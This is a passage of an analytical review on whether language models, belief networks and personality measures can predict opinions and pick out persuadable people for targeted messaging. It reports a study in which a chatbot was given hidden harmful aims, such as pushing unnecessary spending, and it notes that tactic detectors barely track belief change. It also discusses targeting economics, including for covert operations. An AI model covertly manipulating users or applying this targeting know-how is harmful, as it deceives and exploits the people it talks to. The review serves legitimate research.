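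To test predictions about individuals, the researchers compared the models with a lookup table of what people with the same demographics usually answer. On the American survey, the table was right 58.9% of the time, the best language model equalled it, and an ordinary statistical model reached 62.2%. On a survey of values in 63 countries, the table was right 38.8% of the time and no language model did better than 28%.

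Someone who already has good survey data would therefore gain nothing from asking these models to guess opinions from demographics. The models are more useful to someone who has no survey on the question, or has information that does not fit in a table, such as years of posts.

A score for predicting individuals' answers is hard to interpret without knowing what a lookup table would have scored. In *General Decision Models* (2026), the best system predicted 40.4% of answers correctly across 277,500 respondent-question pairs, which could be impressive or poor depending on that comparison.

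Personality data may not help much either. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave six models the demographics and personality traits of 391 people in the UK. None could reproduce the participants' starting opinions on three topics. The models chose neutral positions too often, and the profiles made no consistent difference.

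### Whether newer models do better

Larger and newer models have not done much better in these comparisons. When Jia and colleagues gave models the fullest information, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 all scored between 51% and 54%. In Chen and colleagues' study, the larger models usually beat the smallest one, but none beat the lookup table.

One reason may be that the answers given to a model contain only limited information about a person's other opinions. In Ma and Powell's test, GPT-4o came within about 4 points of a model fitted to the survey. A newer system given the same eight answers might therefore have little room to improve, although the fitted model is only a rough guide to how accurate such predictions can be, because it was fitted to data from fewer than 400 people.

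Another possible reason is the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes research by Binz and colleagues on Qwen, a family of Chinese models. The versions without assistant training got better at predicting human behaviour with each generation, but the assistant versions fell further behind them. Someone who used a model without assistant training might therefore do better than most of these studies suggest.

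### People who do not fit a type

The models' most consistent error is to exaggerate how strongly opinions correlate. In Ma and Powell's survey, the real correlations between opinions ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, while those implied by GPT-4o clustered near −1 and 1. A model that treats a weak tendency as a rule will be wrong about anyone who departs from it.

Ma and Powell's method explains some of this. GPT-4o gave one best guess for each of the five possible answers to the other statement. If those guesses were 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, the implied correlation would be 0.95, even if real people's answers varied widely around each guess. Ma and Powell also tried sampling repeatedly and asking for probabilities, but the results changed little.

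Later studies compared the spread of simulated and real people's answers, and found the same error. Chen and colleagues found that political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The exaggeration remained when the models gave probabilities instead of single answers, and it could mislead someone choosing which group to contact. When the researchers used simulated answers to find the group with the most extreme view on a question, they picked the wrong group in at least half the cases.

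Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, used language models to simulate respondents to three American surveys. The simulated respondents' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as those in the human samples, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. The highest figures came from GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced model in the study. It was tested on only one of the surveys and generated all of each simulated person's answers at once, which may have made them more consistent.

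Converse argued that most voters' opinions are only loosely connected, and that consistent ideology is concentrated among people who follow politics closely. In the simulated publics, almost everyone was as consistent as that minority. Bang and colleagues made the simulations more realistic by giving each simulated person stable departures from the party line. But they assigned those departures at random, so the method cannot identify which real Democrats disagree with the party about guns.

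Jia and colleagues found that accuracy was lowest for people with unusual patterns of answers. None of these studies measured who could be persuaded, but people with unusual answers may be the ones a persuader most wants to find, such as a loyal party voter who disagrees with the party on one important issue. If so, a model given only such a voter's party will tend to predict the party's usual position on that issue and miss the disagreement.

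## Does knowing a person's opinion tell you whether they can be persuaded?

A loyal party voter who disagrees with the party on guns may be open to disagreeing with it on other issues too, or may have defended that one exception for twenty years. A correct guess about the voter's opinion does not show which is true. A persuader also needs to know how much a message would change the voter's mind.

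For people of a given kind, the average treatment effect is:

effect(x) = E[Y with message − Y without message | X = x]

Y is the outcome, such as a parent's rating of the vaccine from 0 to 100, or whether the parent supports it (1 for yes, 0 for no). X is what the persuader knows or has guessed about people in advance, and x is one such description, such as "mother, avoids genetically modified food, probably opposes the vaccine". E means the average over everyone who fits the description. An opinion predictor estimates only one part of this formula, the average of Y without the message.

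Nobody can observe the same person's Y both with and without the message, so estimating the effect requires a randomised experiment. Collecting more opinions can't replace the experiment, because that only adds values of Y without the message.

### Three groups and one message

In a made-up example, a campaign has correctly sorted 3,000 people into three groups of 1,000 and can afford to contact only one group.

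| Group | Support without message | Support with message | People won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Undecided | 50% | 52% | 20 |
| Opponents | 20% | 26% | 60 |

Contacting opponents wins 60 people and contacting the undecided wins 20, even though the undecided look like the natural choice. The undecided may have already heard all the arguments, while some of the opponents had never heard this one. A perfect opinion predictor would give the campaign only the first column of percentages, so the campaign would be just as likely to choose the undecided by mistake.

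The table's numbers are invented, and other numbers could just as easily favour the undecided. There is also a statistical reason to expect undecided people to move more. Suppose a message pushes everyone equally, multiplying their odds of support by 1.22. Support then rises from 50% to 55% among the undecided, from 20% to about 23% among opponents and from 90% to about 92% among supporters. More of the undecided change sides because more of them were already close to changing. So a person's opinion tells you something about whether they can be persuaded if the push is about equal for everyone. The campaign in the table would do worse by relying on that assumption, because its message pushed opponents much harder.

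Real opponents can also be harder to move. In a preregistered experiment with 1,523 people, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that participants were less likely to move toward a model's position when it went against their party. When the position was one standard deviation more opposed to their party, the odds of moving toward it roughly halved (odds ratio 0.51, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.83). Party is only a rough guide to someone's view on a particular proposal, but the result is evidence against a general rule that opponents are the best targets.

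*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) tested more directly whether a person's starting position predicts how much a message will affect them. The field experiment, with over 53,000 college students, studied reminders to renew financial-aid applications before a non-binding deadline. Targeting students with an intermediate predicted chance of renewing on their own worked best, while targeting those with a low chance was detrimental. The researchers could identify the best group because they had randomised the reminders. However, renewing an application is not the same as changing an opinion, and the best group could differ for another message.

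Political campaigns have made the same distinction for years. *Political Campaigns and Big Data* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2014) describes one score for how likely a voter is to support a candidate and another for how likely the voter is to change their mind if the campaign contacts them in a particular way.

The second kind of score is much harder to produce. Suppose the campaign in the table tests its message by sending it to a random half of each group. The estimated effect on the undecided would typically be off by about 3 points due to chance, which is more than the true effect of 2 points. The effects on opponents and on the undecided differ by 4 points, and the estimate of that difference would typically be off by about 4 points too. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the campaign would need more than 8,000 people in each group, even to test just one message on three broad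 groups.

### What selection is worth

Suppose a message moves people by 3 points on average, and its effects on different people have a standard deviation of 2 points. A model's predictions of each person's effect have a correlation of 0.3 with the true effects. The campaign contacts the 10% of people with the highest predicted effects.

If predictions and true effects follow a joint normal distribution (the two-variable version of the bell curve), the top tenth of predictions averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. The average effect on the people chosen is therefore:

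3 + 0.3 × 2 × 1.755 ≈ 4.05 points

With perfect predictions, the 0.3 becomes 1 and the average is about 6.5 points, compared with 3 when people are chosen at random. The next table shows how the result changes with prediction accuracy and with how much people differ.

| Standard deviation of true effects | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 3.09 | 3.26 | 3.88 |
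| 2 points | 3.35 | 4.05 | 6.51 |
| 4 points | 3.70 | 5.11 | 10.02 |

If everybody responds to a message in nearly the same way, targeting gains little even from perfect predictions. Some evidence suggests that people's responses are often similar. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that compared samples of easily recruited volunteers with nationally representative ones. The two kinds of sample often gave similar treatment effects, even though they contained different mixes of people. If effects differed greatly between, say, young and old people, a sample with too many young people would usually give the wrong average. There could still be large differences between groups that make up a similar share of both kinds of sample.

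The assumption that effects are normally distributed also matters. If one person in ten moved by 30 points and nobody else moved at all, the average would still be 3 points, but a perfect model would identify the people who moved. Fears about targeting often seem to assume that there is a small, highly susceptible minority and that the right data would reveal it, but whether one exists depends on the message.

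Choosing whom to contact saves the most money when each contact is expensive. In the main example, 10,000 doorstep visits to the chosen tenth achieve as much as about 13,500 visits to random people. The predictions are therefore worth the cost of about 3,500 visits, and a campaign that had to pay more than that for them would do better to spend the money on extra visits.

If messages cost almost nothing, the campaign can write to everybody. In a population of 100,000, contacting the chosen tenth produces a total shift of about 40,500 points, while contacting everyone produces 300,000. The only people worth leaving out are those whom the message would push the wrong way, about 7% in this example. Using a perfect model to exclude them would raise the average shift across the population only from 3 points to about 3.06. A model with a correlation of 0.3 would almost never predict a negative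 shift, so it would exclude almost nobody.

Even when messages are free to send, there are reasons to choose who receives them. People have limited attention, and one message may use up the chance to send a better one. An operation that wants to stay hidden also has a reason to contact as few people as possible.

### People near the middle of the map

Relative dissonance near 0 on the belief map means that a person is about equally far from both sides of a question. A value this low can arise in very different ways, so without experiments it isn't enough to show that a little persuasion would decide which side the person takes.

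A person whom the map places between the two sides may be ambivalent, with some beliefs that favour each. A good argument might then move them a long way, but so might the next argument from the other side. Another person in the same position may be indifferent and give whatever answer a recent message suggested, then forget it within a week. A third may hold a firm opinion for reasons the map does not include. For example, a mother whose child had a bad reaction to an earlier vaccine may be certain about the COVID vaccine, even if her recorded votes on religion and taxes place her exactly between the two sides.

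Suppose that, among 100 people with low relative dissonance, 30 are ambivalent and move by 8 points, 30 are indifferent and move by 4, and 40 have firm opinions and do not move. The average is 3.6 points, only slightly more than the 3 points a campaign would get from people chosen at random in the earlier example, and the indifferent people's shift may not last. A different mix could make the measure useful, or make it worse than choosing people at random.

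Low values also seem to be common on the Debate.org map, so a rule that selected people near the middle would include a large share of everyone on it. Many would be near the middle because they had recorded few relevant opinions.

No published study appears to have tested whether relative dissonance identifies persuadable people. To test this, researchers could place people on a map, send a message to a random half and compare the message's effect at different levels of relative dissonance. They would also need to ask people how certain they were, to distinguish those who are torn from those whose reasons the map doesn't capture. Questioning people again later would show whether any change lasted.

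### Forecasting an effect without an experiment

If a language model could predict how much a message would change a person's opinion as accurately as it predicts the opinion itself, a persuader could avoid most of the expense of running experiments. The usual method is to describe a person to the model, ask it to predict their answer with and without the message, and calculate the difference.

Language models predict the average effect of an experimental treatment on a whole population surprisingly well. *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026) assembled 70 survey experiments on representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 simulated the responses, and the effects inferred from them correlated strongly with the real ones. These predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. The correlation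 remained high for experiments that were still unpublished when the model's training data ended, so the model was not just repeating results from that data. But it consistently overestimated effect sizes. It also did less well on a second collection of 15 very large studies that each tested many interventions, although pooled expert forecasts were no better there.

Such forecasts help someone choose a message, but choosing whom to target also requires predicting how its effect differs between people. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), the predictions in an earlier version of the GPT-4 work had a correlation of 0.85 with average effects but low correlations with differences by characteristics such as gender and ethnicity. They also correlated weakly with the results of field experiments, which are closer to a real campaign than surveys are.

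Simulations of psychology experiments show a similar weakness. *The AI interviewer* describes research by Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 experiments with GPT-4 in place of people. The model reproduced 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Some interactions involve two parts of an experiment rather than differences in how kinds of people respond, so this is indirect evidence about targeting.

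The most direct attempt to forecast who responds is an MIT doctoral thesis, *Language Models as Opinion Models* (Brannon, 2025), which used 28 randomised experiments to test predictions of both average effects and how effects differ between people. Without training on those experiments, methods based on language models predicted the differences better than a combination of strong conventional methods did. Further training on news coverage from the time of the experiments raised performance to more than three times the baseline. A model with 400 million parameters nearly matched one with 8 billion, so such predictions need not be expensive.

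The improvement did not carry over well to experiments or demographic groups that Brannon had held out of training. This is a serious limitation for a persuader trying a new message on a new audience. Brannon takes the failure as support for contextual theories of persuasion, in which the same kind of person responds differently depending on the subject and circumstances. A tripled score can also still be low. If the baseline had a correlation of 0.05 with the true differences (an invented figure), tripling it would give 0.15, and the top tenth in the main example would move by about 3.5 points instead of 3.

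### Lifelike answers and wrong effects

A model that simulates people can predict their opinions closely and still be wrong about how a message would change them. Suppose a group of parents would rate a vaccine at 40 without a leaflet and 43 with it. One model predicts 40 both times, so its answers are off by 0 and 3 points, but it misses the leaflet's effect. Another predicts 55 and 58, so it is off by 15 points each time but gets the effect right. Someone who tested both models on ordinary survey answers would choose the first, which is worse at predicting the leaflet's effect.

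*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) looked for this problem in a climate experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Participants had received either no intervention or one of 11, such as information about the scientific consensus or a request to write a letter to a future generation. Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) received each participant's background, including age, education, possessions and political orientation. They predicted the person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and performance on a task that could get up to eight trees planted, all on a scale of 0 to 100.

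| Average error, in points | Language models | Conventional statistical models |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 24.3–26.1 | 23.0–23.7 |
| Treatment effects | 8.7–9.4 | 4.3–4.4 |

The language models predicted individual answers nearly as well as statistical models fitted to human data, but their error in predicting treatment effects was about twice that of the statistical models. The errors were largest for the tree-planting task, but the same pattern appeared for beliefs and policy support.

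Li and Ji also found a correlation of only 0.10 across countries between the language models' error in answers and their error in effects, so realistic answers for a country did not indicate accurate effects there. Part of the reason may be noise in the experiment. There were only about 80 participants per condition in each country, spread over 62 countries and 12 conditions, so the measured effects were probably uncertain by several points. That would weaken any correlation, but it does not explain why the language models did so much worse than the statistical models against the same measurements.

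Making predictions more realistic could make estimates of treatment effects less accurate. The researchers tried to pick the best way of instructing the models using only people who had received no intervention, as a persuader without experimental results would have to do. Showing the models real answers from similar people gave the most realistic predictions, but it increased the error in treatment effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku on the tree-planting task, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Having the model reason from a person's values to their beliefs and sense of obligation reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations, but a persuader who tested only for realism would not have reliably picked this method.

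One cause was language models' tendency to exaggerate how closely opinions go together, which also appears in simulated surveys. Among the human participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and tree planting was only 0.11. It was 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated data and 0.75 with the values-based method. A model that overstates the link between belief and behaviour will predict that a message that changes beliefs also changes behaviour. Li and Ji also rewrote some interventions to support the opposite conclusion. Predicted attitudes generally moved in the expected direction, but predicted tree planting showed no consistent pattern.

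They found in two more climate experiments, covering 12 and 27 countries, that more realistic answers again did not consistently come with more accurate predictions of effects. All three studies concern climate and used small models well behind the best systems of late 2026. A stronger model might predict effects better, but its designers could not demonstrate this by showing that its answers resemble people's. For the same reason, the scores for inferring opinions in earlier studies don't show whether a model can tell who can be persuaded.

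### When simulated people are easier to persuade

The error is easiest to see when simulated and real people go through the same persuasion. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) had about 1,200 Americans read a statement or talk to a chatbot that encouraged environmentally friendly behaviour. Language models played two more groups of similar size, which went through the same procedure. The "simulated" participants were based on the real participants' traits, and the "synthetic" ones were invented people.

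The table shows changes after a chatbot conversation that did not use personal information, converted to a 100-point scale.

| Outcome | Real people | Simulated participants | Synthetic participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policies | +1.4 | +5.0 | +10.1 |
| Intention to act | +0.7 | +10.7 | +18.7 |

The simulated participants were closer to the real ones than the synthetic participants were, so information about actual people helped. But the simulated participants' intentions still rose about 15 times as much as those of the real participants. When Doudkin and colleagues analysed the real people separately, what someone thought beforehand predicted almost everything about what they thought afterwards, and the chatbots' effects were mostly close to zero.

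The synthetic participants' responses exaggerated the effects and also ranked them unreliably. A constant exaggeration alone would not matter much to somebody who only wanted to rank messages or people, since multiplying every effect by 15 would leave the order unchanged. The researchers had used 15,000 synthetic participants to choose four persuasion strategies from a longer list, but most of the four then failed to move real people. For reported behaviour, the strategies that produced larger changes in synthetic participants tended to produce smaller ones in people (a correlation of −0.97). That correlation comes from only four strategies and tiny human changes, so it may be largely noise, but it gives no reason to trust the ranking.

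Language models may be too easy to persuade because a model that has just read an argument for recycling has little else to base its answer on, while the real participants had jobs, habits and years of opinions about recycling. Training that makes assistants agreeable probably adds to the problem, though this experiment did not test that.

### Predicting change from the conversation itself

Models have predicted persuasion more successfully when they can read the conversation. For *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues recruited 1,035 people in the US and UK who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. For some participants, the researchers gave the chatbot a hidden aim, either harmful, such as encouraging unnecessary spending, or beneficial. Some versions of the chatbot also used a personal profile. Participants rated a related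 belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers revealed the hidden aims at the end.

Four models, one of them GPT-4o itself, then read each conversation and the person's first rating, and predicted the second rating. The predicted changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the real ones. But the models made these predictions after the conversation was over, and what they read could include replies such as "you've convinced me". A persuader deciding whom to contact has no such evidence, so it would be wrong to put 0.4 into the selection formula above, where it would raise the average effect in the top tenth from 3 points to 4.4.

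The first rating itself may also explain part of the correlation. A person who starts at 98 has almost no room to go up, and extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people answer again, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. A change between two ratings includes any change that would have happened without the conversation, so it is not a treatment effect.

Information that a persuader might have in advance added little. When Shen and colleagues gave the models each person's demographics and personality scores, GPT-4o's correlation went from 0.460 to 0.453 and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 0.384 to 0.424. The other two models' correlations hardly changed. The models also had the conversation, which may have made the profile redundant, so this does not prove that profiles are useless before a conversation. Finding out which traits go with changing one's mind would require separate data.

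Even with the whole conversation, the models' predictions of how far each person's opinion moved were off by 14 to 17 points on average. The actual changes averaged 3.3 points, with a standard deviation of about 22. Shen and colleagues say the models underestimate how far people move, but their results are mixed. GPT-4o's average prediction was too low, at about 2 points, while those of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 were too high, at 5 to 6.

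The researchers also tested whether existing tools for detecting manipulation, which look for deceptive language or known tactics in a text, could measure how much someone's belief had changed. Nearly all the tools' scores had correlations close to 0 with the size of the change. The exception, an overall persuasiveness rating from 1 to 5, had a correlation of only 0.14. A chatbot can use an obvious tactic on someone who ignores it, or change someone's belief a lot with a plain suggestion. Detecting tactics is therefore a different task from measuring their effect, both for a persuader choosing an approach and for a company trying to protect its users.

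### Combining simulations with a small experiment

Simulations may be more useful alongside human experiments than as a replacement for them. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o play the participants in three experiments on foreign policy judgments. In one, people chose how to respond to an epidemic after reading about either the lives a policy would save or the lives that would be lost. The simulations matched the human results on whether each treatment had an effect and in which direction. When participants decided in groups, the direction matched the human results in five of six comparisons.

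The researchers then used the simulated answers to adjust estimates from human samples that overrepresented some groups, and this sometimes improved the estimates. The method uses real responses to correct the model's bias, so the simulation can still help when it is wrong about the size of an effect.

They recommend using simulations to decide which treatments are worth testing on people. A propagandist could do the same and spend less on messages that wouldn't work. But the three experiments tested well-known biases, which are probably among the easier effects for a model to predict. Zhu and colleagues warn that a simulation could correctly predict that describing a choice in terms of losses makes people take more risks on average, yet fail to identify which people are most sensitive to that description.

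## What distinguishes people who change their minds?

If a simulation can't identify the people most sensitive to a message, perhaps some measurable feature of real people can. One candidate, drawn from the belief map, is whether a person's beliefs conflict with one another. People with conflicting beliefs may be readier to change some of them.

### Conflict among beliefs

Dalege and van der Does (2022), in *Using a cognitive network model of moral and social beliefs to explain belief change*, turned this idea into a number called network dissonance. They score each belief from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Each pair of beliefs has a link, whose strength is the correlation between the two across people after allowing for all the other beliefs. The dissonance of belief i is a sum over its links to every other belief j:

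H_i = Σ w_ij × |b_i − b_j|

Here b_i and b_j are the person's scores on the two beliefs and w_ij is the strength of the link between them. Suppose a mother trusts scientists (0.8) but thinks vaccines don't work (−0.6), and the link has a strength of 0.4. The pair contributes 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56 to her dissonance. If she thought vaccines worked fairly well (0.6), it would contribute only 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Her network dissonance is the sum of the contributions from all the pairs.

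Relative dissonance, the measure from the Debate.org map, compares a person's distances from the two sides of one question. Network dissonance measures how badly the beliefs a person already holds fit together. In theory, people who notice such a conflict will change something to reduce it. But the mother can either raise her opinion of vaccines to 0.8 or lower her opinion of scientists to −0.6, and either change reduces the pair's contribution to network dissonance to zero.

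To test the theory, Dalege and van der Does screened 2,482 Americans from a nationally representative panel and selected 1,832 who had at least slight doubts about genetically modified food or childhood vaccines. They analysed the 979 who completed all three survey waves, 549 of whom answered questions about modified food and 430 about vaccines. Participants rated 20 beliefs, some moral (e.g. whether vaccines benefit children) and some about what other people think (e.g. what share of doctors consider vaccines safe).

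Participants gave these ratings four times over about a month. In the second wave they answered twice, and most of them read a message about safety between the two sets of questions. The message quoted the National Academies of Sciences and came in several versions, such as one that emphasised scientists and another that emphasised tradition. A control group for each topic read no message.

People with higher network dissonance before the message changed their beliefs more by the end of that session (a correlation of 0.24). Dissonance at the end of the session predicted change over the next ten days more weakly (0.13). These correlations account for about 6% and 2% of the variation in how much people changed. Taking account of the strength of the links improved the prediction slightly, as the correlation during the session fell from 0.22 to 0.16 when the researchers counted every link equally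 (the 0.22 differs from the 0.24 because they calculated it differently).

Dissonance did not predict whether people would move towards or away from accepting the scientific consensus. Overall, 62% of participants moved towards it and 38% moved away. Among people who read a message about modified food, those with high dissonance tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. For vaccines, this pattern was clear only among people who had started out negative, of whom there were just 43.

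### Why people in motion may be poor targets

Dissonance predicted the amount of change during the session just as well in the control groups, who had read nothing. This is the study's most important result for a would-be persuader, because it means that dissonance identifies people whose answers are likely to change whether or not anyone tries to persuade them, rather than people on whom a message would have a large effect.

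In an invented example, 30 of 100 people with high dissonance would move towards the vaccine and 25 away from it if nobody contacted them. If the numbers are the same after they read a leaflet, more than half of them have changed their minds but the leaflet has had no net effect. None of the real vaccine messages did significantly better than no message, although three of the five about modified food did during the session.

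Careless answering could explain part of the correlation. Someone who clicks at random will give conflicting answers, which raises their dissonance, and will give different answers the next time, which looks like a change of mind. But random clicking would tend to pull extreme averages towards the middle, so it does not easily explain why people who were negative and had high dissonance became more negative.

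In the Santa Fe Institute's *Study: new model for predicting belief change* (2022), Dalege said that a campaign might want to target people with some dissonance, but that those people might resolve it in a way the campaign did not want. The study can't show whether the sceptics became more sceptical because of the messages or would have done so anyway, because its analysis of the direction of change covered only people who had received a message.

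Dalege and van der Does also suggest aiming a message at whichever of a person's beliefs has the highest dissonance, because they expect it to change more than a low-dissonance belief would. They did not test this. The control groups give reason to doubt it, since a message may not be able to steer a belief that is about to change by itself.

### Whether central beliefs are harder to change

A belief is central if it has many strong links to others. Several theories of belief systems predict that central beliefs resist change because linked beliefs hold them in place. If this were true, a persuader could use a belief map to start with a person's least central beliefs, or to select people for whom the target belief is not central.

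Brandt and Vallabha (2023), in *Inter-attitude centrality does not appear to reduce persuasion for political attitudes*, tested the prediction that central attitudes are harder to change. They used moral reframing, which means arguing for a position by appealing to values that its opponents hold, such as telling conservatives that protecting the environment keeps the country's land pure. They measured attitudes before and after the message in one experiment with 890 American conservatives and two with 1,305 and 1,293 liberals. Moral reframing worked in nine of 12 attempts. Central attitudes were no harder to change than peripheral ones, whichever attitude the researchers targeted and however they measured the structure of people's beliefs.

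A later preprint, *Central attitudes in political belief systems are more resistant to change*, suggests why the theories seemed plausible. In surveys that followed 2,731 Americans over time, central attitudes were more stable than peripheral ones. In experiments with 2,195 people, messages against central attitudes provoked more negative thoughts and emotions, and participants rated the arguments worse. But the messages changed central attitudes about as much as peripheral ones.

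High dissonance in a belief network predicts that a person's answers will change, and centrality predicts that an attitude will stay where it is. Both seem more useful for predicting what happens without a message, and neither has proved to be a good guide to how much difference a message makes. The preprint also gives reason not to judge a message by how people react to it, because someone who calls an argument terrible may still move as far as someone who finds it reasonable.

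Centrality may still matter despite these results. A small difference could have gone undetected, and moral reframing may be unusually good at influencing central attitudes because it appeals to values people care about. *Cognitive structural approach to message design* (2026) still says that central concepts may be harder to influence, though it acknowledges Brandt and Vallabha's contrary evidence. It recommends targeting them anyway, on the grounds that they are likely to have the largest effect on judgments and behaviour.

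Centrality can also mean how important a belief is to a particular attitude. *When Information Affects Attitudes* used a language model to ask people about an attitude they held deeply and the beliefs behind it. Factual counterarguments weakened both the beliefs people had described as central and relevant beliefs they had not mentioned, and these effects lasted at least a week.

### What happens during a conversation

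Most experiments measure opinions only before and after a message, so they can't distinguish people who changed their minds at once from people who reached the same opinion gradually. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) measured people's opinions after every message. In its system, PersuasionTrace, GPT-5 argues against whichever side the participant leans towards on claims such as "Social media are making people stupid".

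The researchers sorted the sequences of ratings into two clusters. The 44 people in the first finished about 4 points closer to the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale, and the 40 people in the second finished about 44 points closer. People in the second cluster typically moved a long way early in the conversation and then drifted part of the way back. For example, someone might start at 30, jump to 80 and finish at 74.

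The clustering method (k-means) divides any data into as many groups as the researchers request, even if people vary along a smooth range, so the clusters don't show that about half of people are persuadable and half are not. Moore and colleagues say that the clusters mostly reflect how far people moved overall. They also formed the clusters from the changes themselves, so a persuader could not know which cluster someone belonged to until after the conversation.

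This analysis included only 84 people, out of 255 completed conversations in the whole project. Asking people for a rating after every message may also have affected their answers, for example by making them reluctant to contradict earlier ones.

The researchers also examined the chatbot's style. People in the high-movement cluster had received more emotional appeals, but the chatbot was replying to them, so it may have used more emotion with people who were already responding to it. Appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion, both in 32 of the project's conversations and in 750 debates from an earlier experiment. Moore and colleagues present this as evidence that people differ in which styles persuade them, but the result is an average across everyone and would also occur if appeals to authority worked equally badly on all of them.

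### Simulating a person with linked beliefs

Moore and colleagues also built a simulated person whose beliefs form a small Bayesian network, a set of linked statements in which the probability of one depends on the others. For the claim about social media, one linked belief might be that short videos reduce attention spans. The team built networks for 27 claims, averaging about 3.5 supporting beliefs each.

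When a persuader sends a message, a language model breaks it into separate arguments and identifies which beliefs each one concerns. The network then raises or lowers the probability of those beliefs. The researchers have made the simulated person responsive to logic, emotion or authority, and an argument has more effect if it is relevant and its style suits that person. Finally, a language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

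This design corrects a fault of ordinary simulations, which are too easily swayed by repetition. The researchers tested a "naive" persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. When a language model simply played a person, this persuader changed its opinions more than GPT-5's arguments did and ranked second among six persuaders. In one case, the simulated person's agreement that governments should have the right to censor the internet rose from about 3% to 92%. Repetition moved the Bayesian version less than real arguments did, and the naive persuader ranked last.

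Another language model rated how human the simulated conversations and changes of opinion looked. The Bayesian version scored 81 out of 100, real people scored 80 and the ordinary simulations scored about 64. Moore and colleagues separately tested how well the simulations predicted what a person would do, using one claim and 76 people who had also rated the supporting beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian version and 0.145 for each of the two ordinary simulations. The researchers treat this as a pilot result.

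The simulator can't discover who is persuadable, because its designers decide in advance how each simulated person responds to different kinds of argument. Its main use would be to compare messages. Moore and colleagues call their findings provisional and warn that a faithful simulator could help someone manipulate people more effectively. They also doubt that building a separate network for every claim would be practical, or that one network would suit everybody, since people differ in which beliefs they consider relevant.

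### Personality and trust in AI

A persuader might look for a susceptible type of person instead of mapping beliefs. The title of a 2026 study by Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues makes the boldest recent claim of this kind: *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*. In the project, called Talk2AI, 770 Italian adults each had a weekly conversation with a chatbot for four weeks, for a total of 3,080 conversations. Each person kept the same topic (climate change, health misinformation or maths anxiety) and the same language model, one of four, throughout.

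After each conversation, participants rated how strong they found their original arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views. The researchers tried to predict these ratings from personality, background, features of the conversation and signs of engagement, such as how much each person wrote. Their best model explained 34% of the variation in self-reported change. People who reported more change tended to trust language models more, to be more agreeable and extraverted, and to score higher on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard.

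The first model explained 34% of the variation, but its predictions were still off by about 25 points on a 100-point scale (the root-mean-square error). A second model, which treated differences between individuals separately, explained only 17% with the measured features. Each person also appears in the data four times. Unless the researchers kept each person's four conversations together when they divided the data for testing, some of the first model's accuracy could have come from using age, household and questionnaire scores to match people to their own responses in other weeks.

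The larger problem is that participants reported their own change of mind, and someone who trusts chatbots may be readier to say that a chatbot influenced them, whether or not their opinion moved. Participants' ratings of their original arguments mostly stayed the same. Carrillo and colleagues interpret self-reported change as a sense of having been influenced rather than as lasting belief change. They asked about trust before every conversation, so by the second week a participant's trust could partly result from the first week's conversations.

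The study also had no group that did not talk to an AI, so it cannot separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of thinking about a topic for four weeks. The conversations may not have been a strong attempt to persuade, either. The researchers designed them to encourage reflection, and early on offered participants ready-made replies that challenged the chatbot, such as asking whether it was sure.

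Dropout limits how far the results apply to people in general. The researchers invited 2,545 people chosen to represent Italian adults, but only 814 completed all four conversations. Those who did probably liked talking to chatbots more than those who didn't. People with certain traits tended to report more change, but the study did not find a group of people whom chatbots could not persuade, so the "only" in its title greatly overstates the evidence.

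### When other studies test the same traits

The most relevant preregistered test is in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, which found that people changed their views less when a model argued against their party. Before collecting the data, the researchers listed six factors that might affect how persuadable people are. Five concerned the person: their trust in language models, familiarity with them, belief that the models are neutral, interest in politics and range of news sources. The sixth was whether the model argued against the person's party.

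The 1,523 participants each considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For some proposals, but not others, they first talked to a model for three minutes. None of the five personal features significantly changed the model's influence after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Two seemed to matter before the correction, but each effect reversed depending on whether the model had instructions to argue for a side, which the researchers treat as noise. For example, people more interested in politics seemed easier to influence when the model had no such instructions and harder when it did.

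The model's instructions mattered much more. When the researchers told a model to argue for one side, people moved 10.6 percentage points more than when the same models discussed the topic naturally. The natural conversations had no detectable effect. Differences between kinds of people are hard to detect, so the study could have missed modest effects of trust or political interest. But it probably would have detected a strong, general tendency for trusting people to be persuaded more easily.

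*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) also found that trust in AI did not predict how much people were persuaded. The estimated effect was close to zero (a standardised coefficient of 0.04). Self-reported knowledge of AI did not predict persuasion either.

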